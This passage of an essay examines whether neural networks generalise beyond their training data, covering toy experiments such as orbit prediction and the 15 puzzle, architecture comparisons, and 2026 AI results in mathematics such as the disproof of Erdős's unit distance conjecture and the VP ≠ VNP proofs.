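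The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. Their test was also easier than the original one, because every sun had the same mass and they looked for the force in the transformer's internal values without checking whether the transformer could use it in a new task. The transformers with long records predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of noise. An ellipse is also a correct rule for a single planet, though it would stop being correct if another large body came close. Liu and colleagues only speculate that a network that computes forces would do better on such unfamiliar cases.

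### Two routes to the same position

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on five architectures, using the same data for each. They trained each network to predict the next move in a sequence of left and right moves along a line with five positions. All five networks predicted only legal moves. The researchers then trained them on small new tasks in which the correct answer depended only on the current position. A network that keeps track of the position should give the same answer for any two sequences that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the LSTM scored 0.78, two newer designs called Mamba and Mamba-2 scored 0.57 and 0.62, a plain recurrent network scored 0.57, and the transformer scored 0.48. The four architectures that outscored the transformer update an internal state after every move, much as a person would keep track of a position on a line.

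On the board game Othello, all five did poorly. Some of their errors reflected a tendency to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. A network trained to reconstruct the board often got it wrong, but its boards still had the right set of legal moves. The original training had rewarded only predicting moves, so the networks could ignore anything else about the board.

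A more striking failure of this kind involves the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles into order on a 4-by-4 grid with one empty square. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small GPT model on a million solutions to randomly scrambled puzzles. Each listed the starting board and then the moves a fixed algorithm made to solve it. On 3,000 new puzzles, the model reproduced the algorithm's exact moves in 2,996 cases and solved two more by another route. The puzzle has over ten trillion solvable arrangements, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

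Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from being solved. The model made a few wrong moves and tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Bhatia attributes the failure to the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million examples probably include none. But the model had completed thousands of puzzles, each time making the correct last move from a board one move from solved. It handled that position correctly after a long series of moves but failed when the test presented it as a starting board, like the networks that gave different answers for the same place on a line.

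The solved board is about as close to the training examples as the scrambled boards that the model solved, at least if we compare boards square by square. Among a million random boards, the closest one to any given board typically matches it on about nine of the 16 squares. So distance doesn't explain the failure. The solved board differs in that the model has to stop without moving any tiles. In training, a long series of moves almost certainly followed every starting board, so "always start by moving tiles" fitted the data as well as "stop when the puzzle is solved". Marcus's training set of even numbers also lacked the examples needed to tell two rules apart.

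### Architecture, data or training?

In several of these experiments, researchers changed one thing and compared the results.

| What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Recurrent network with or without a stack or tape | Only networks with one extended tasks that need a stack or tape |
| Architecture | Rotary or learned positions | 100% or 37% correct at three times the training length |
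| Architecture | A planet's last two positions or last 100 | Mainly forces or mainly ellipses |
| Data coverage | More or less of an arithmetic table | Faster or slower generalisation |
| Data coverage | Random or ordinary position numbers | Better results on longer inputs with random ones |
| Training procedure | With or without weight decay | Modular addition learned or only memorised |
| Training procedure | Noisy or exact past positions | Stable or diverging orbits |

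The SCAN results belong mainly under training procedure, because the successful network was a standard transformer, though its training examples were also very different. The 15 puzzle belongs less clearly under data coverage, because a network that tracked the board itself might have handled the easy puzzles without seeing one as a starting position.

More data only sometimes makes up for an unsuitable architecture. Training a transformer with learned positions on sequences of 48 tokens would give it the position vectors it lacked, but it would still fail from position 49 onwards. Delétang and colleagues found no amount of data that was enough for recurrent networks without a stack.

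## Do today's large models go beyond their training data?

Today's large language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, more than anyone could read. When a model answers a hard question correctly, it may only be repeating an answer from its training text. A test of whether it can do more than repeat has to use questions whose answers don't appear in that text, even as close variants, such as the same problem with different numbers or in another field's vocabulary.

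It is easy to misjudge whether a model has gone beyond its training data. In October 2025, OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the model had instead found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, said that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution.

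Famous problems that specialists have worked on for decades are the best test of whether a model can go beyond its training data, because someone would almost certainly have noticed if a solution had already been published. In 2026, AI models solved many such problems.

### Hundreds of new answers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro,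 a paid version of the company's chatbot (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

The low success rate doesn't weaken the evidence much. Someone who guesses on 4,000 yes-or-no questions gets about 2,000 right, but nobody can guess a long proof, because a single wrong step can ruin it.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains that someone still has to check whether the code states the intended theorem. For example, a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is false because it allows zeros, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, and its code proves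 only a corollary.

Some of the new answers contradicted what most experts believed. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81, and researchers have asked ever since how low the exponent can go. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that many were extremely confident it was 2 (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). In November 2026, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, whereas a model that repeated the most common opinion in its training text would have answered 2.

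### One disproof in detail

A new answer can come from old methods. The clearest case for separating new answers from new methods is a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 and an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane (OpenAI, 2026). With four points, a square of side 1 gives four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles of side 1 that share a side give five.

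For large n, Erdős used a square grid. If all the points have whole-number coordinates, two of them are √1105 apart when the differences a and b between their coordinates satisfy a² + b² = 1105. This equation has 32 solutions, including (4, 33) and (9, 32), so each point far enough from the edge has 32 partners at that distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 makes this distance 1. 1105 works well because it is 5 × 13 × 17, a product of three primes that are each a sum of two squares. Multiplying by another such prime doubles the number of partners but requires a larger grid, and the available primes keep getting bigger. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

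The model found arrangements that beat this limit. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the model's proof, which replaces the grid with richer number systems. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi, and among such numbers the prime 5 splits into two factors, (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing between the two factors doubles the number of partners. In a number system with 2d dimensions, a prime can split into d such pairs of factors, which allows up to 2ᵈ choices, so the same few primes give far more partners.

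The extra dimensions also require more points, because the construction collects points from a region in all 2d dimensions before projecting them onto a plane. Suppose each extra pair of dimensions doubles the number of partners and multiplies the number of points by 1,000. Then n = 1,000ᵈ points have 2ᵈ partners each, which is about n^0.1. Unlike in the grid, this exponent doesn't shrink as n grows, so the conjecture fails.

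The argument works only if the number of points needed per dimension stays limited. That number depends on a quantity called the root discriminant, which can grow with the dimension. The proof therefore uses an infinite class field tower, a family of number systems in which the root discriminant stays bounded. Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that such towers exist.

The main components were old. Erdős's grid is the two-dimensional case, and number theorists had known about the towers for 60 years. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), a follow-up to the disproof, cites earlier work that builds error-correcting codes from number fields. The model's contribution was to apply the towers to a question about points in a plane and work out an argument that connects the two.

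Most mathematicians had assumed the conjecture was true and tried to prove it. Bloom thinks the model succeeded because it kept exploring approaches that people would have considered a waste of time, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI Model Overturns an 80-Year-Old Classic Conjecture* (Nan Boyi, 2026). The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result the first produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself (quoted in *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans*, Ars Technica, 2026).

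The proof recombines known ideas, much as an image generator can recombine patches of its training images. But each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones, while a picture made of patches only has to look plausible. Combining ideas into a valid proof therefore requires knowledge of what they imply. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the recombination claim, that networks rearrange what they have seen without capturing the rules behind it.

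A different company's model later found the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that runs many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and carries partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. Without internet access, the system reached the disproof's central construction after 15 rounds and produced a 22-page draft. The team knew by then that the conjecture was false, so the result is stronger evidence that the system can build a counterexample than that it would decide to look for one.

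### More and less original methods

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two ways of combining the entries of a table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large table, but the best known method for the permanent of an n-by-n table takes about 2ⁿ steps. The new proofs confirm Leslie Valiant's conjecture from the late 1970s that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n.

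Both proofs begin with a difficult "compression" step and end with diagonalisation, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used diagonalisation in 1891 to construct a number missing from any given list of numbers, by making it differ from the first number in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. Most of the originality seems to lie in the compression step. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *Two AI Companies Publish Proofs of "VP≠VNP" on the Same Day*, reports that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, said the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that had directly targeted the relation between the permanent and the determinant, so the models did more than carry out the plan already in the literature.

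The search for elliptic curves of high rank is at the other extreme. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Between August and November 2026, searches with AI raised the record to 30, 31 and then 32. No training text contained the new curves, so they pass the test for new answers.

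But all of them came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November. One of the searchers, Samuel Li, has since found other surfaces that work about as well. He estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. They have found three of rank at least 32. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three, thinks settling this would take a new idea. Lewis Combes, who worked with him, sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

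Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes were still among Erdős's problems, which differ from much of mathematics. The November results extend well beyond Erdős's problems, but they still concern problems that people had already stated precisely.

### Physics from a library of old books

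Another way to rule out a stored answer is to train a model only on text written before a discovery. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Several groups have tried smaller versions of this test, according to *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), which draws on a report in *Nature*.

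Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He described to it observations that older physics had trouble explaining, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it a thought experiment that had helped Einstein towards general relativity, in which a passenger in a closed lift can't tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing him to the floor.

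The model mostly failed, even though Hla had done part of the work for it by choosing which observations mattered. Its output once included the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but didn't develop it. More often the output imitated the language of old physics texts without relating the phenomena to one another.

Nick Levine, also an independent researcher, and his colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930 and asked it to predict later discoveries. They found it hard to keep newer information out, and the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Historical documents are often misdated, and digitisation adds further errors.

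This kind of leakage makes successes hard to interpret, because the model may have read about the discovery, but it doesn't explain failures. Those may be due to scale, since independent researchers can't train anything close to the largest current models, and far less text survives from before 1930 than companies now use for training. A small model trained on modern text would probably also struggle to derive quantum mechanics from a few hints. The experiments therefore give little information about what a frontier-sized model with the same cut-off would do.

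### Can language models jump?

In the January 2026 paper *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argued that current language models cannot make leaps like Einstein's. In his view, major scientific advances usually come from abduction, which means reasoning from a specific puzzling phenomenon to a new explanation, rather than from finding a pattern in a large amount of data. When scientists do this, data is often scarce or conflicts with accepted theory. Language models, by contrast, learn correlations from many examples and return the statistically most likely answer.

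The mathematical results of 2026 count against the last part of this argument. If models only returned the conclusion that their training texts made most likely, their answers would have matched Erdős's view on unit distances and the majority view on matrix multiplication. But these results don't settle whether a model can make the leaps Zahavy has in mind. People had chosen the problems, and logic alone determines whether a finished proof is correct. A physicist, by contrast, has to decide which of many small discrepancies deserves a new theory and then wait for experiments to test it.

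Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, takes a position in between. He regards the disproof of Erdős's conjecture as a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions instead of finding the answer by brute force, but he points out that it combined ideas already in the literature. He doesn't think current models can infer a general law from sparse data. His team's orbital model supports this view, since it predicted planets' orbits well without learning Newton's law. Zhang Jiaxin also reports that Mullainathan proposes judging models by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as how well they predict.

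### The transistor prediction

The forum post *The Extrapolation Problem* makes a more specific prediction, that GPT models will be "forever incapable" of producing the schematics for a transistor using only training data and prompts from 1930 or earlier. Experimenters may give the model the correct physical constants and much more computing power than anyone had in 1947, when the transistor was invented. The post argues that current neural networks can't extrapolate, and that more data only widens the region in which they interpolate. It says a model that produced the schematics would refute this claim.

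A success on this test would be hard to interpret. As the post notes, Julius Lilienfeld had already proposed a field-effect transistor in 1926. His American patent appeared in January 1930, so a training set that met the rules could contain drawings of such a device. An earlier cut-off would remove the patent, but one before 1926 would also remove Schrödinger's equation, which the author expects the model to use.

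Levine's model has roughly the right cut-off, but nobody seems to have published a transistor test with a model of this kind, and nobody has reported one with a frontier-sized model. The specific prediction is therefore untested. The general reason behind it is now harder to defend, because the same broad family of models has since produced proofs that no text contained. Defenders could reply that these proofs lie within the region that mathematical literature covers, but they would then have to specify, before seeing the results, how they measure that region.

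### Does the dataset decide?

None of this shows that large models go beyond their data because of their architecture. One reply to the transistor post argues that the assumptions built into a network matter less than those it learns from data. Transformers came to match convolutional networks on images, even though only convolutional networks have locality built in.

In the 2023 essay introduced in the first section, James Betker claims that networks trained on the same data converge to the same behaviour, given enough weights and training. Two experiments from the same year support this. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann trained plain MLPs, which have no built-in information about the layout of an image, on millions of images. After further training on CIFAR-10, the MLPs classified about 95% of its test images correctly, close to what convolutional networks achieve.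 In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images and then adapted them to ImageNet. The networks reached 90.4% accuracy, about the same as transformers trained with similar amounts of computing.

However, the MLPs did not catch up on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, where they reached only about 58% accuracy. More data can make up for a poor choice of architecture, but the amount needed may be too large to collect.

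A 2025 comparison suggests that some gaps even widen with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, which preceded them in language modelling, with different amounts of computing. The transformers' error fell with a better exponent, so their advantage grew as computing increased. For example, if an LSTM needed C^1.2 units of computing to match a transformer that used C units, it would need about 4 times as much at C = 1,000 and about 16 times as much at C = 1,000,000. The researchers found little such difference in scaling for many smaller design changes. Likewise, when Teney and colleagues redesigned the activation functions of small transformers in 2026, predictions of ordinary text hardly improved.

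These comparisons mostly measure performance on data like the training data, where Betker's claim is most plausible. If the examples cover a region densely enough, any flexible network that fits them well has to give similar answers there. The networks can still disagree elsewhere, so two networks with the same score on a standard test can have learned different functions. For example, the transformers with rotary and learned positions trained on the same short sequences but gave very different answers on longer ones.

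Betker could reply that a large enough dataset would include the longer sequences too. That may be enough for most everyday uses. But no dataset contains the solution to an open problem, so the reply doesn't settle whether two architectures with equal test scores would be equally good at solving one.

### What else goes into a frontier result

Results from frontier AI systems can't show whether large models go beyond their training data, because the network is only one part of each system. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom, translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate program checks every step. A timeline published by Lean includes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which proved nine Erdős problems in May 2026. According to Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*,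 OpenAI claimed in 2026 that a system of 10,000 agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, but disputes about the discovery remain.

A checker can turn a rare success into a reliable one. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one of every 1,000 attempts. A user who can't tell good proofs from bad ones gains almost nothing. If a program rejects every invalid proof, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof. The result then depends on the number of attempts and the checker as much as on the network. The network still has to make valid proofs far more likely than chance would, because random text would practically never contain a proof as long as the one about unit distances. According to Nan Boyi, even the abridged record of the model's reasoning for that proof runs to more than 75,000 words.

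Long reasoning also matters because a language model adds each token it writes to its own input, so it can build on intermediate results that were not in the question. For example, a model that had learned only the 100 sums of two single digits and how to carry could add any two 50-digit numbers by writing out each step. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ pairs of such numbers, so practically none would have occurred in training, although each step would have. Even if every step were an interpolation between familiar examples, the conclusion of a long argument could be far from all of them.

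Reinforcement learning also makes it less clear what counts as training data. A model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. When a proof checker gives the reward, the model learns from arguments it produced itself. Another reply to *The Extrapolation Problem* raises this possibility with the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. A model trained this way can go well beyond human text while staying close to examples it generated earlier. Companies publish little about these examples, so outsiders can't measure how far a new proof is from the nearest example.

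The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP illustrate how little we can infer about models' architecture from their output. Aaronson thinks the proofs' techniques look similar. This could support Betker, since both companies' models were presumably trained on much the same mathematics, but the models may also have similar architectures and training, or the problem may have only one accessible solution. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to train different architectures on the same text, with the same reinforcement learning, search and tools, and give them the same open problems. No company has published such a comparison at frontier scale, where each additional architecture would require another very expensive training run.
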